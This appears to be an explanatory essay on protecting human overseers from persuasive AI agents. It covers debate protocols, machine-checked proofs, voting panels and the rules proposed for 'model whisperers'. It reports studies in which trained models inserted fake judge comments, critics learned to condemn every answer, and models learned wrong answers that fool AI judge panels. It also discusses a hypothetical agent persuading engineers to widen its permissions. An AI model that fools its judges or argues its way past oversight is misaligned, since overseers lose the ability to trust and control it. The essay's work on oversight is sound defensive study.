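A debater that replies after reading the other's latest message gets an extra chance to attack. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Four language models debated 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. In the sequential format, the second speaker saw the first speaker's message before writing its own. In the simultaneous format, both wrote without seeing the other's message for that round.

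The second speaker won far more than half of the sequential debates in five of the six model pairings. The judge was another language model, so the size of the effect in people is unknown, but the company can easily guard against it by having both sides submit their messages at the same time and showing them to different engineers in different orders.

The same study offers modest support for the idea that lying is harder. The researchers first asked each model for its own view several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. The models won more often when they argued for the view they had given. But when another AI compared individual arguments, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewards these qualities may therefore favor a debater arguing against its own view. The questions had no correct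 answers, so the study cannot show whether debate led the judge to the truth.

### Debaters trained to win

In Rahman's and Carro's experiments with human judges, the debaters followed instructions but had not been trained to win. Training gives a debater thousands of chances to learn what persuades a judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first case of such training making the judge more accurate, after an earlier attempt had failed to show this. Larger experiments followed in 2026, with an AI weaker than the debaters as the judge.

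Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model as a judge that was not updated during training. When the judge saw only the solution, it approved more and more wrong answers as training went on. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

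The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program graded the answers directly. The peaks differ only slightly. The more important difference is that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic and declined without it.

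Debate worked this well only with a word limit on the critic. In early runs without one, the critic's messages grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless some rule restrains them. Instructions alone did not restrain them. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions but rewarded them only for getting a solution rejected, and those critics learned to attack as much as the others.

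Wells and colleagues (2026), in a research update on training models through debate games, also had one AI propose solutions to maths problems and another attack them. The proposals became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and a weak judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In debates with an extra exchange, some critics agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in their final message, when the other side could no longer reply. The researchers blame the debate format, in which the critic gained only by attacking and had the last word.

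Better proposals may be enough for someone who is training a model and will later use it without a critic. The engineers, however, need good verdicts, so a judge who rejects good requests is a failure even if the requests improve. Wells and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements and a penalty for false objections, which look like better rules than letting the critic speak last. Giving the critic the last word might prevent some wrong approvals, which usually do more harm than wrong refusals. But if the critic condemns everything, its objections won't help the engineers tell good requests from bad ones, and they will learn to ignore them.

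Longer debates may also help. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, letting the first system rebut the critic made up for much of a weaker judge's disadvantage, though both sides had started using bold type and bluffing. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) simulated training by picking the most successful of many attempts, and also found that longer debates made the judge harder to exploit. Optimising both sides worked no better, within the margin of error, than optimising the proposer against a fixed critic. If that holds more widely, the server company may not need to keep making its critic more persuasive.

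In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Their paper on the same work, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), cites a comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the stronger system improved.

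Nobody knows where human judges stand on that scale. People may resist some tricks that work on a small language model, such as comments that impersonate the judge. But they get tired, and nobody has trained an AI against them for long enough to find out which other tricks work on them. The judge in an ordinary debate still reads free text, so the format gives no protection against an AI that can persuade the judge with a single message.

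### How little a judge has to read

In theory, a judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

Suppose the server agent claims that a computation on the access logs found no intrusion. The computation has 1,024 steps, each combining two yes-or-no values into a new one.

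1. The agent writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic accepts the computation or names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge reads the critic's choice, which takes 10 bits.
4. The judge reads the agent's result for that step and the two values that went into it, which takes 3 more bits.

Suppose the chosen step should give a 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the agent wrote a 1 for inputs of 1 and 0, it made a mistake and loses. The judge has read 13 bits and made one simple check. In general, a computation with s steps needs at most log2(s) + 3 bits, so a million steps need only about 23.

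The main theorem extends this to a very large class of questions, called PSPACE/poly. For an input of n bits, these are exactly the questions that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. Roughly, they are the questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, however long it takes, possibly with the help of notes that depend only on n. The judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input requires reading at least about log n bits.

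If software showed the engineers only the 13 bits, neither AI could send them free text, so both would have less opportunity to persuade them.

But the theorem assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so the critic always finds the wrong step. It also assumes that the judge can read the original data and knows how the whole computation should work, but nobody has written down a computation for deciding whether an agent deserves wider permissions. The theorem counts only the bits the judge reads, not the length of the transcript, which in the example contains all 1,024 results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models can require so little reading from the judge.

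### Arguments too large to check

The most serious objection to debate is that the critic may be unable to find the error. An AI may be able to build an argument with thousands of parts, one of them false, where neither the judge nor the honest debater can tell which one, even if the debater knows the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two different primes. The debater might divide the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The critic can quickly test whether the number is prime, but no known method on ordinary computers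 will find the factors of a large enough number in a reasonable time. A critic who picks a range at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false claim.

The server agent could do something similar by accident. It might justify a large change to the company's software with 1,000 statements about how the parts interact, one of which is wrong, and a critic of equal ability might be unable to find the error.

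In prover-estimator debate, the first system, the prover, still breaks the question into parts and answers each one. The critic, called the estimator, gives a probability for each answer instead of having to name the false one. If the prover can't tell which answer is false either, it will struggle to show that these probabilities are wrong. The estimator can therefore compete with the prover even when it can't find the flaw in the argument.

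The guarantee holds only if the question breaks into parts in a stable way, so that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Even then, it holds only on average across many questions, so the protocol could fail on the one that matters. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that the reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way, which makes it harder to learn through training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first full version of the protocol with trained language models. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they still present the result as a study of misaligned incentives.

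Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026 that removes two of these weaknesses. The critic may object that an argument is too fragile. If the objection is correct, the argument loses, even if its conclusion is true. Otherwise, the critic picks one part of the argument by a weighted random draw, and the debate continues on that part until it reaches a claim a person can judge directly.

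In one example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a wrong one. But if the first debater says that 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the result and the critic might have to examine all 50 to find it, so the rule bans arguments like this.

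The measure of fragility is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each part of the argument gets a weight, chosen so that any set of parts whose reversal would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example with 66 papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 papers, ρ is 50. If all q parts of an argument must be true, ρ is q.

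If the argument has d levels, one run of the protocol has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing a false conclusion. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. About 190 runs would raise the chance to 95%, and each run ends with at most one human judgement. Checking every branch would take 99^3 human judgements, or almost a million.

This is an improvement because the guarantee applies to each question separately, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the critic doesn't have to know which part is false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can consult human judgement only by asking people questions.

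But many of the server company's safety arguments are of the banned kind. The claim that an agent can't alter the record of its actions is true only if every possible route to the record is closed. If there are 500 routes, ρ is 500. The protocol would reject this argument, which is probably better than accepting it unchecked, but the engineers would still need a way to find out whether the record is safe.

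Debate can also go wrong when every part of the argument is true. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that pieces of evidence often share assumptions or methods, and that current forms of debate cannot account for this well. If the server agent cites 20 successful tests that all ran on the same unrealistic copy of the system, a critic could check each test and find nothing wrong. The critic would have to argue that the 20 tests provide little more evidence than one, and how much they provide is a matter of judgement.

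### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof can handle arguments in which every part must be true. The agent writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program checks every step, even if there are a million. Barring a bug in the checker, persuasive wording or repetition cannot get an invalid step accepted. This is valuable because AI systems can write false proofs that look right to people, which Bowkis and colleagues list among the errors of current models.

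A valid proof can still mislead if the agent chooses what to prove. The agent might prove that its repair program never deletes an entry from the record of its actions, and a busy engineer may conclude that the record is safe. The program could still write false entries, stop recording for an hour, or start another program that the proof doesn't cover. The proof may also depend on an assumption about how the file system behaves, which the checker accepts because it can't inspect the file system.

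The engineers should therefore write the statement themselves before the agent starts work, and list every assumption they are willing to allow. This takes skill, and a persuasive agent could influence them while they draft it by suggesting a convenient definition. They can reduce the risk by drafting the statement without the agent, then asking a separate critic to describe a disaster the statement would permit.

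Most of the engineers' decisions can't be settled by a proof. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Whether shorter outages are worth the risk of letting an agent work unsupervised at night is a fuzzy question. The engineers could demand a proof that the repair program cannot change or interrupt the recording software, and hold a debate about whether the night repairs are worthwhile.

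## Several independent overseers

The server company can ask more than one person to judge whether shorter outages justify a risky permission. Suppose three engineers read every request, and the agent persuades each of them to approve a harmful one 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and all three must approve, a harmful request gets through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases the agent has an argument that persuades everyone. To keep each engineer's overall rate at 30%, the rate in the other cases must be (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 22%. The panel then fails

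0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22³ ≈ 11%

of the time. Adding two more engineers lowers this to about 10.05%, and no number of engineers brings it below 10%. Nobody could discover the problem by looking at one engineer's record, because each engineer is wrong 30% of the time in both situations.

### Voting rules and their costs

In the earlier example, 90 of every 100 requests are sound and 10 are harmful. If each engineer approves 90% of the sound ones, and judges them independently, the common voting rules give these results:

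| Approvals needed | Sound requests approved (of 90) | Harmful requests approved (of 10), independent errors | Harmful requests approved (of 10), shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer decides alone | 81 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Any one of three | 89.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Two of three | 87.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| All three | 65.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| All five | 53.1 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

A majority vote approves fewer harmful requests than a single engineer and blocks fewer sound ones. Requiring unanimity is safer still, but it blocks another 22 sound requests. If the engineers' errors are independent, unanimity prevents 1.9 more harmful approvals than a majority vote, or one for about every 12 additional sound requests blocked. With the shared weakness, it prevents only one more for the same 22. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when a request affects the software that records the agent's actions, but it almost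 certainly isn't for routine restarts. The company can use a different rule for each type of request.

When three engineers review an agent's requests in shifts, an agent that can take a refused request to the next shift needs to persuade only one of them. No sensible company would choose this rule for important permissions, but it could adopt it by accident. Each request should therefore go to all three at once, and a refusal should stand until the facts change.

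Every engineer has a veto under a rule that requires unanimous approval, and also under one that approves a request unless somebody objects. The first rule counts silence as refusal, and the second counts it as approval. Suppose each engineer is too busy to read 20% of requests, and errors are independent. The first rule then lets through 1.4% of harmful requests and 37% of sound ones, while the second lets through 8.5% and 78%. The agent could also exploit the second rule by sending its requests when everyone is busy.

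If the engineers can't tell sound requests from harmful ones, no voting rule will fix that. In the original example, the agent at full strength got 90% of its sound requests and 90% of its harmful ones approved. Three such engineers would unanimously approve 73% of each, so a tenth of the approved requests would still be harmful.

A majority vote can even be less reliable than a single overseer. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem states that the majority vote of a large enough group of independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, but almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. A misleading argument that persuades 60% of engineers would persuade a majority of three independent engineers about 65% of the time.

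### How much another overseer adds

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates random noise in people's answers, which enough samples can see through, from errors that people make systematically. Most real panels have some of both. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses a standard formula for how much the share of mistaken judges varies from case to case:

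variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K,

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. When ρ is 0, doubling the panel halves the variance. When ρ is 1, adding judges does nothing.

The invented 10% weakness gives a correlation of about 0.26. By this measure, three engineers are equivalent to about two independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than four.

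Some evidence suggests that people share weaknesses of this sort. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI debates about detective stories. They found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Three engineers who are all impressed by jargon will therefore tend to make the same mistake.

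### Persuasion without lying

Even a judge who reasons perfectly and hears no lies can make many wrong decisions if the persuader controls the evidence. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this with a model they called Bayesian persuasion, after the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, although only 30% are guilty. He chooses which investigation to run and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

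A complete investigation of 100 defendants would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead designs one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 implicated defendants are guilty, which just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts all 60.

The judge makes 30 mistakes, the same number she would have made by acquitting everybody. The investigation therefore doesn't improve her accuracy, but it gives the prosecutor twice as many convictions as a complete investigation would.

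If a share p of defendants is guilty and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least t, the prosecutor can get up to p / t of them convicted, as long as p is below t. With 30 guilty defendants, a judge who required 90% certainty would convict about 33 people, 3 of them innocent.

If the server agent chooses which tests to run on the copy of the system, it is in the prosecutor's position. It could pick tests that all sound repairs and many harmful ones would pass, then report every result accurately. The engineers can demand more certainty or, better, choose the tests themselves.

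Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that the prosecutor can commit to reporting whatever he finds, which makes his evidence more credible than an agent's might be. It also assumes that the judge knows exactly how weak the investigation is, so engineers who mistake an easy test for a hard one would do worse than she does.

### Persuading a group

Adding two judges who see the same report and apply the same standard doesn't change the verdicts, because all three convict the same 60 defendants. Under some voting rules, the prosecutor can get more convictions by sending each judge a separate report.

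Suppose two of three judges must vote to convict. The prosecutor arranges for all three reports to point to guilt when the defendant is guilty. For 45 of the 70 innocent defendants, he arranges for two of the three reports to point to guilt, and varies which two. Each judge sees 60 reports of guilt, of which 30 are correct, so a report of guilt just meets her standard. If each judge votes on her own report alone, they convict 75 defendants.

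| Votes needed to convict | Convictions with one public report | Convictions with private reports |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 60 | 75 |
| Four of seven | 60 | 82.5 |
| All judges | 60 | 60 |

Under majority rule, a larger panel helps the prosecutor because he has more ways to spread his misleading reports. If the judges must be unanimous, he has to mislead all of them about the same defendant, so reporting to them privately doesn't help him. Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko (2019) studied private persuasion more generally and worked out the best strategies for several goals, including persuading a required number of people.

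In the private scheme, the judges would discover the trick if they compared reports before voting. All three reports agree when the defendant is guilty, so any disagreement proves that the defendant is innocent. The server company can use the same defence by requiring that everything the agent writes to one engineer also goes to the other two. The engineers can share the agent's messages without telling each other how they intend to vote.

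Judges also differ in how strict they are. Arjada Bardhi and Yingni Guo (2018) analysed a persuader who needs unanimous consent from people with different standards and different but related stakes in the outcome. If the persuader can tailor the evidence freely, it leaves the strictest members only just willing to approve. If the evidence for each member can concern only that member's own stake, the persuader gives the most demanding members good information and relies on some of the others to rubber-stamp the proposal. In either case, adding a lenient engineer provides little protection, while adding a strict one may force the agent to give someone better evidence.

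A persuader can also give information to a few key members whose support then sways the rest, which Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole (2007) described as a persuasion cascade. Suppose each engineer would approve a harmful request 30% of the time alone, but 70% of the time after hearing that a respected colleague had approved it. If they vote in turn, the chance that all three approve rises from 2.7% to 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. Caillaud and Tirole also found that a proposal's sponsor benefits when the members' interests are closely aligned with one another, since the others can then learn more from one member's support.

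These are models of ideal reasoners, so their numbers won't carry over to a team of tired engineers. But they do show that you learn little from "three people approved it" unless you also know the voting rule and what each person had read and heard.

### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues studied groups as well as individuals in their 2026 experiments, where debate made single judges more accurate and consultancy did not. Of the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, 18 switched from the right answer to the wrong one and 16 switched the other way. Of the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 4 switched to the wrong answer and 19 to the right one. But confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68). An overseer who feels surer after a long talk with the server agent shouldn't assume that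 she understands the request better.

To study voting, the researchers sorted 216 people who had read debates in three of the experiments into 72 groups of three. They formed these groups afterwards rather than assembling live panels, and everyone in a group had read the same debate. They then compared the groups' majority verdicts before and after reading.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
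|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | n/a |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | n/a |
| People in discussion groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who discussed with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Weighted voting, which gives confident judges' votes more weight, produced the highest accuracy in the human experiments. The groups voted both before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This rise mostly measures the effect of reading the debate, not of voting.

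Voting itself probably added about four percentage points to accuracy. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, almost exactly the rate the groups achieved. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, a difference that could easily be luck.

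Voting also did not protect groups in which most members shared a false belief. The researchers had asked all the judges for their general beliefs about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a supersonic aircraft. In the 36 groups where most members began with a true belief, the majority verdict was right 30 times after the debate. In the 36 where most began with a false belief, it was right only 15 times, up from 7 before the debate but still below the 18 expected by chance.

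Discussion had no measurable effect on accuracy. The 127 people who took part talked in groups of two to four for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Seven switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Average confidence across all 127 rose from 56 before the debate to 71 at the end of the discussion. In another experiment, one person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers, and the small gain in accuracy could easily have been due to chance.

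With samples this small, a modest benefit or harm from discussion could have gone unnoticed. The engineers might also gain more from talking than these strangers did, because each engineer may know facts the others don't. But the results give the company no reason to make its engineers agree before they vote.

The debaters in these experiments argued for assigned statements and could not search for whatever would fool a given panel. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata on this danger, which they call judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They argue on theoretical grounds that juries might reduce the danger, and predict that larger juries won't help if the jurors share a bias. They also argue that a protocol must cope with the worst claim an AI could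 reach, so good average accuracy is not enough.

### Panels of AI judges

A company with only three engineers might add AI judges, which cost little and are always available. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges. They instructed each judge to start from a true or a false general belief about the topic, so that the panels were split 2–1 or 4–3. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models from three companies, with different personas.

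| Method | Final accuracy, three judges | Final accuracy, seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, copies of one model | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, copies of one model | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion, copies of one model | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion, different models | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was statistically significant. The largest, for weighted voting, already existed before the judges read the debate.

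Requiring three judges, all copies of the same model, to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Most of the loss came from panels whose majority began with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Under this rule, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with only 5% for judges in the majority.

Among three copies of one model that were not required to agree, a judge who disagreed with the other two gave up a correct starting belief more often (25.8% of the time) than a false one (17.7%). The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, clearly so with seven judges (11.1% and 27.8%). Discussion also improved the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. It is unclear whether the different models or the different personas helped, and the researchers did not test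 voting in mixed panels.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* had small models judge whether answers were correct, then tested every possible three-judge jury drawn from the best five. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. If three judges that accurate had made their errors independently, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

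*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. A small model wrote programs for 120 recent coding problems, and three AI judges decided whether each program was correct without running it. Hidden tests then established which programs worked. Individually, the judges accepted 44.5%, 25.7% and 60.0% of the wrong programs. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 6.9% of the wrong programs. In fact, all three accepted 16.4%, or 2.38 times as many.

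Even a unanimity rule would therefore have passed about one wrong program in six. The figure comes from roughly 210 wrong programs, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 12% and 22%. Two of the three judges were Qwen models, the same family as the model that wrote the programs. A more varied panel might do better, although the judge from another family was the most easily fooled of the three.

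### Persuaders that learn what a panel accepts

The agent can exploit a shared weakness without knowing about it. Zhou trained a language model on school maths by letting it judge its own answers and rewarding the ones it accepted. The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. During training, it went from accepting 72% of its answers to accepting 94%, while only about 20% of its answers were right throughout.

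The wrong answers had also become more convincing to other judges. A panel of three models from different families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, on average over three runs. In one run, all three judges newly accepted 255 wrong answers. For 117 of these, no judge had accepted the model's earlier wrong answer to the same question.

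Zhou then used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, which should have made cheating harder. But the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger model that had played no part in the training was also fooled more often, with its rate of wrong approvals rising from 56% to 85%. An agent trained on its overseers' approvals could similarly learn which arguments work on all of them.

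A theorem in the same paper explains why changing the voting rule would not have solved this:

1. Every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, and is at least as likely to accept a more plausible one.
2. Under any ordinary voting rule, an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection.
3. So the panel as a whole is also at least as likely to accept a more plausible answer.
4. If a wrong answer looks so plausible that every judge is almost certain to accept it, the panel is almost certain to accept it too.

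If three judges each independently accept a very plausible false answer 95% of the time, a unanimity rule still accepts it 86% of the time. An answer has to look more plausible to pass a unanimous vote than a majority vote, but neither rule shows when a very plausible answer is false.

An unusual voting rule that treats agreement as suspicious could escape the theorem. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan analyses courts and committees that somebody has captured. If a captured court manufactures unanimity, then unanimity is a sign of capture, and the best defence is a rule that doesn't allow conviction on a unanimous vote. A court that has been packed but whose dissenters are still free to speak needs a different defence.

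This would be a bad rule for the server company's ordinary requests. In the example with the shared weakness, all three engineers approve about 66 sound requests and only one harmful one. A rule that accepted requests with two approvals but rejected those with three would lose those 66 sound requests and let through only 22 others, along with one harmful one. Agreement is suspicious only where honest people would normally disagree. If the engineers usually split over requests for wider permissions, but all three quickly and enthusiastically approve one, somebody should look at it again.

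Changing what each judge did before voting was a much better defence in Zhou's experiments. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the other answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that forms its answer independently will accept a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, so its rate of wrong approvals can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% for this judge.

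The method requires judges who can do the task. On the coding problems, it made the weakest judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. It also worked best where there was a single right answer to compare. Which permissions an agent should have is a much more open question, but each engineer could still read the outage log first and write down which permissions, if any, would have shortened those outages. If she has written "restart services at night" and the agent asks to edit the recording software as well, she will notice the difference before she reads its argument.

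### What independence requires

Three signatures count as three judgements only if the company keeps the engineers' sources of error apart.

The three engineers should each read the agent's request alone, before hearing a colleague's enthusiastic summary of it. The agent should send all three the same text, so that it can't privately tell each of them a different story. The same text could still mislead all of them, but the company can reduce that risk by giving each engineer different evidence to go with it. One might examine the outage log, another the recording software and a third the agent's past proposals. The agent must not decide which engineer gets which evidence.

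They should also vote separately and in writing, before anyone knows how the others voted. Voting in a meeting where the senior engineer speaks first risks the sort of cascade that Caillaud and Tirole described. The engineers can talk afterwards, since discussion may well reveal a fact that two of them missed. But the company should keep the first votes on record and not require a unanimous final statement, because a lone objection may be the only sign that something is wrong.

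Different backgrounds matter because debate did not fully correct the misconception in groups whose members all began with it. Three engineers who trained together, built the servers together and have worked with the agent for a year will probably share assumptions about what it can do. Replacing one with a security auditor and another with someone responsible for customer data might help more than doubling the size of the panel. At least one member should be hard to please. The company should also check that the new members understand the requests, because a varied panel is no use under majority rule if its members are usually wrong.

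Finally, the engineers should not all rely on the same adviser. If they all ask the same AI assistant to summarise the agent's request, an error in its summary affects all three votes. If the assistant misleads everyone in 10% of cases, the group's error rate again has a floor of 10%. Using three assistants may not help much if they all come from one model family, and an assistant built on the same model as the agent is a particularly poor choice. Human advisers can cause the same problem, for instance if all the engineers ask the one colleague who knows the agent well.

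The company can test whether its engineers' errors are independent. It could slip 100 harmful requests of its own into the queue over a year, cancel any approved ones before they take effect, and compare the engineers' separate votes. If each engineer approves 30 of them and their errors are independent, all three should approve about 3 of the same ones. If all three approve the same 11, they have a common weakness, and reading those requests may reveal it. A good result would be less informative, because the people who write the test requests may not think of the argument the agent would find.

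## Combining the safeguards, and the ways around them

The server company can use several safeguards at once, but some make others less useful. A three-day delay helps mainly because it gives the engineers time to check the agent's claims. If the agent may only answer yes or no, it gives no reasons for them to check. The engineers could use the three days to investigate the question themselves, but then they would have little need to ask the agent.

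Debate also conflicts with a strict word limit. In ten words, a critic can't name the outage the agent left out, say where to find it in the log and explain why it matters. But some limit helps, since the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments won by writing at length until the researchers capped the length of their arguments.

Keeping voters away from the agent makes it harder to find enough of them. One of the three engineers has to work with the agent each week, which leaves two to vote. If they take turns, all three will have spent a week with it by the end of the month. The company therefore needs someone on the panel, perhaps a security auditor, who never works with the agent.

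Other safeguards make each other stronger. If every claim must have a source, the engineers know where to look during the three-day delay. A question to the agent normally restarts the delay, but the company can allow one without restarting the delay if the agent is limited to a narrow answer, such as the name of a log file.

### A procedure for the permissions request

For the request to make repairs at any hour, the company might arrange the safeguards like this:

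1. The agent files a notice that lists the permissions it wants and gives no reasons.
2. Three voters who don't currently work with the agent read the outage log. Each writes down which permissions, if any, would have shortened the outages.
3. The agent submits one page, with a source and an exact quotation for every claim. Software rejects a page that is too long or lacks a source.
4. A critic built on another company's model gets 150 words to object, and the agent gets 150 words to reply. Both then submit a last statement of 50 words at the same time.
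5. The agent has no contact with the voters for three days. One voter checks the outage log, another the recording software and another a sample of past proposals.
6. The voters decide separately and in writing. Each permission needs three approvals, and silence counts as refusal.
7. Any permission they grant expires after 30 days.

Suppose the agent argues that outages average 90 minutes at night and 30 minutes by day because at night it has to wait for an engineer to wake up. Both averages are correct, but one of the ten night outages lasted nine hours because the building lost power, and the agent could not have shortened it. The other nine averaged 40 minutes, so waiting for an engineer probably adds about 10 minutes rather than an hour.

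The source rule doesn't catch this, since the log supports both figures. The page limit doesn't either, though it leaves little room for a vivid account of the worst night. The critic has the log and a reason to look for the nine-hour outage, and can report it in one sentence. If the critic overlooks it, the voter with the log may still notice it, because the log has only ten rows and that outage is far longer than the rest.

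If the critic misses the problem 40% of the time and she misses it half the time, the argument gets past both 20% of the time, assuming they fail independently. But if the log didn't record why each outage happened, they would probably both miss it.

Even then, the agent gains very little from the argument. The voters might let it restart services at night for 30 days, which saves about ten minutes per outage. They have no reason to give it access to the recording software, because none of them wrote that down in step 2 and an argument about night outages doesn't support it. The procedure works well here partly because the mistake is easy to find in a record the agent can't change. A misleading argument about what might happen next year would be much more likely to succeed.

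### Staff who talk to the AI but can't give it anything

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* has a more detailed set of rules, mostly for a developer that has just trained a new model and doesn't know how persuasive it is. Its main recommendation is to appoint "model whisperers", the only people at the company who talk to the new model. They can't write the company's code, change access permissions or alter the rest of its infrastructure, so a model that persuaded one of them couldn't get that person to do any of these things for it.

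Whisperers work in pairs, and the two should have very different backgrounds. They can't talk to each other directly, and one acts as a content filter, approving each of the model's answers before the other sees it. If the one who reads first is easier to persuade, her approval protects neither of them. The model should also keep no long-term memory of the conversations or of who the whisperers are, which makes it harder to persuade one person gradually over months.

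The time limits need to be combined with a word limit, because they still allow the AI to send a lot of text. They permit less than one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour, so over an eight-hour day a whisperer could have four hours of contact and receive almost 60 messages. The full-speed AI in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged 294 words per message. At that length, the whisperer would receive more than 17,000 words in a day, about nine times as many as that AI used in a whole conversation.

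An appendix treats the whisperers rather like people with security clearance. The company screens them for psychological health and low neuroticism, and repeats the screening every few months. It may also prefer people with little online presence, because the model can know less about them. Whisperers never move to other jobs in the company, especially jobs that involve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's long-term direction. Anyone who tries to get around the limits or bring other people into contact with the model loses the post within 24 hours.

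The author proposes whisperers and pairs only for the period before release. The server company can't copy them exactly, because its engineers need the agent to keep the servers running, but it can make sure that whoever is working with the agent can't widen its permissions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval oversee it. An engineer on call at night would get to sleep if the agent handled night repairs, which is a reason to find voters outside the on-call rota.

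### What fails if the assumptions are wrong

The proposal assumes that manipulation is hard to detect, that people the AI has persuaded can't persuade others in the same way, and that no single message is enough to persuade someone.

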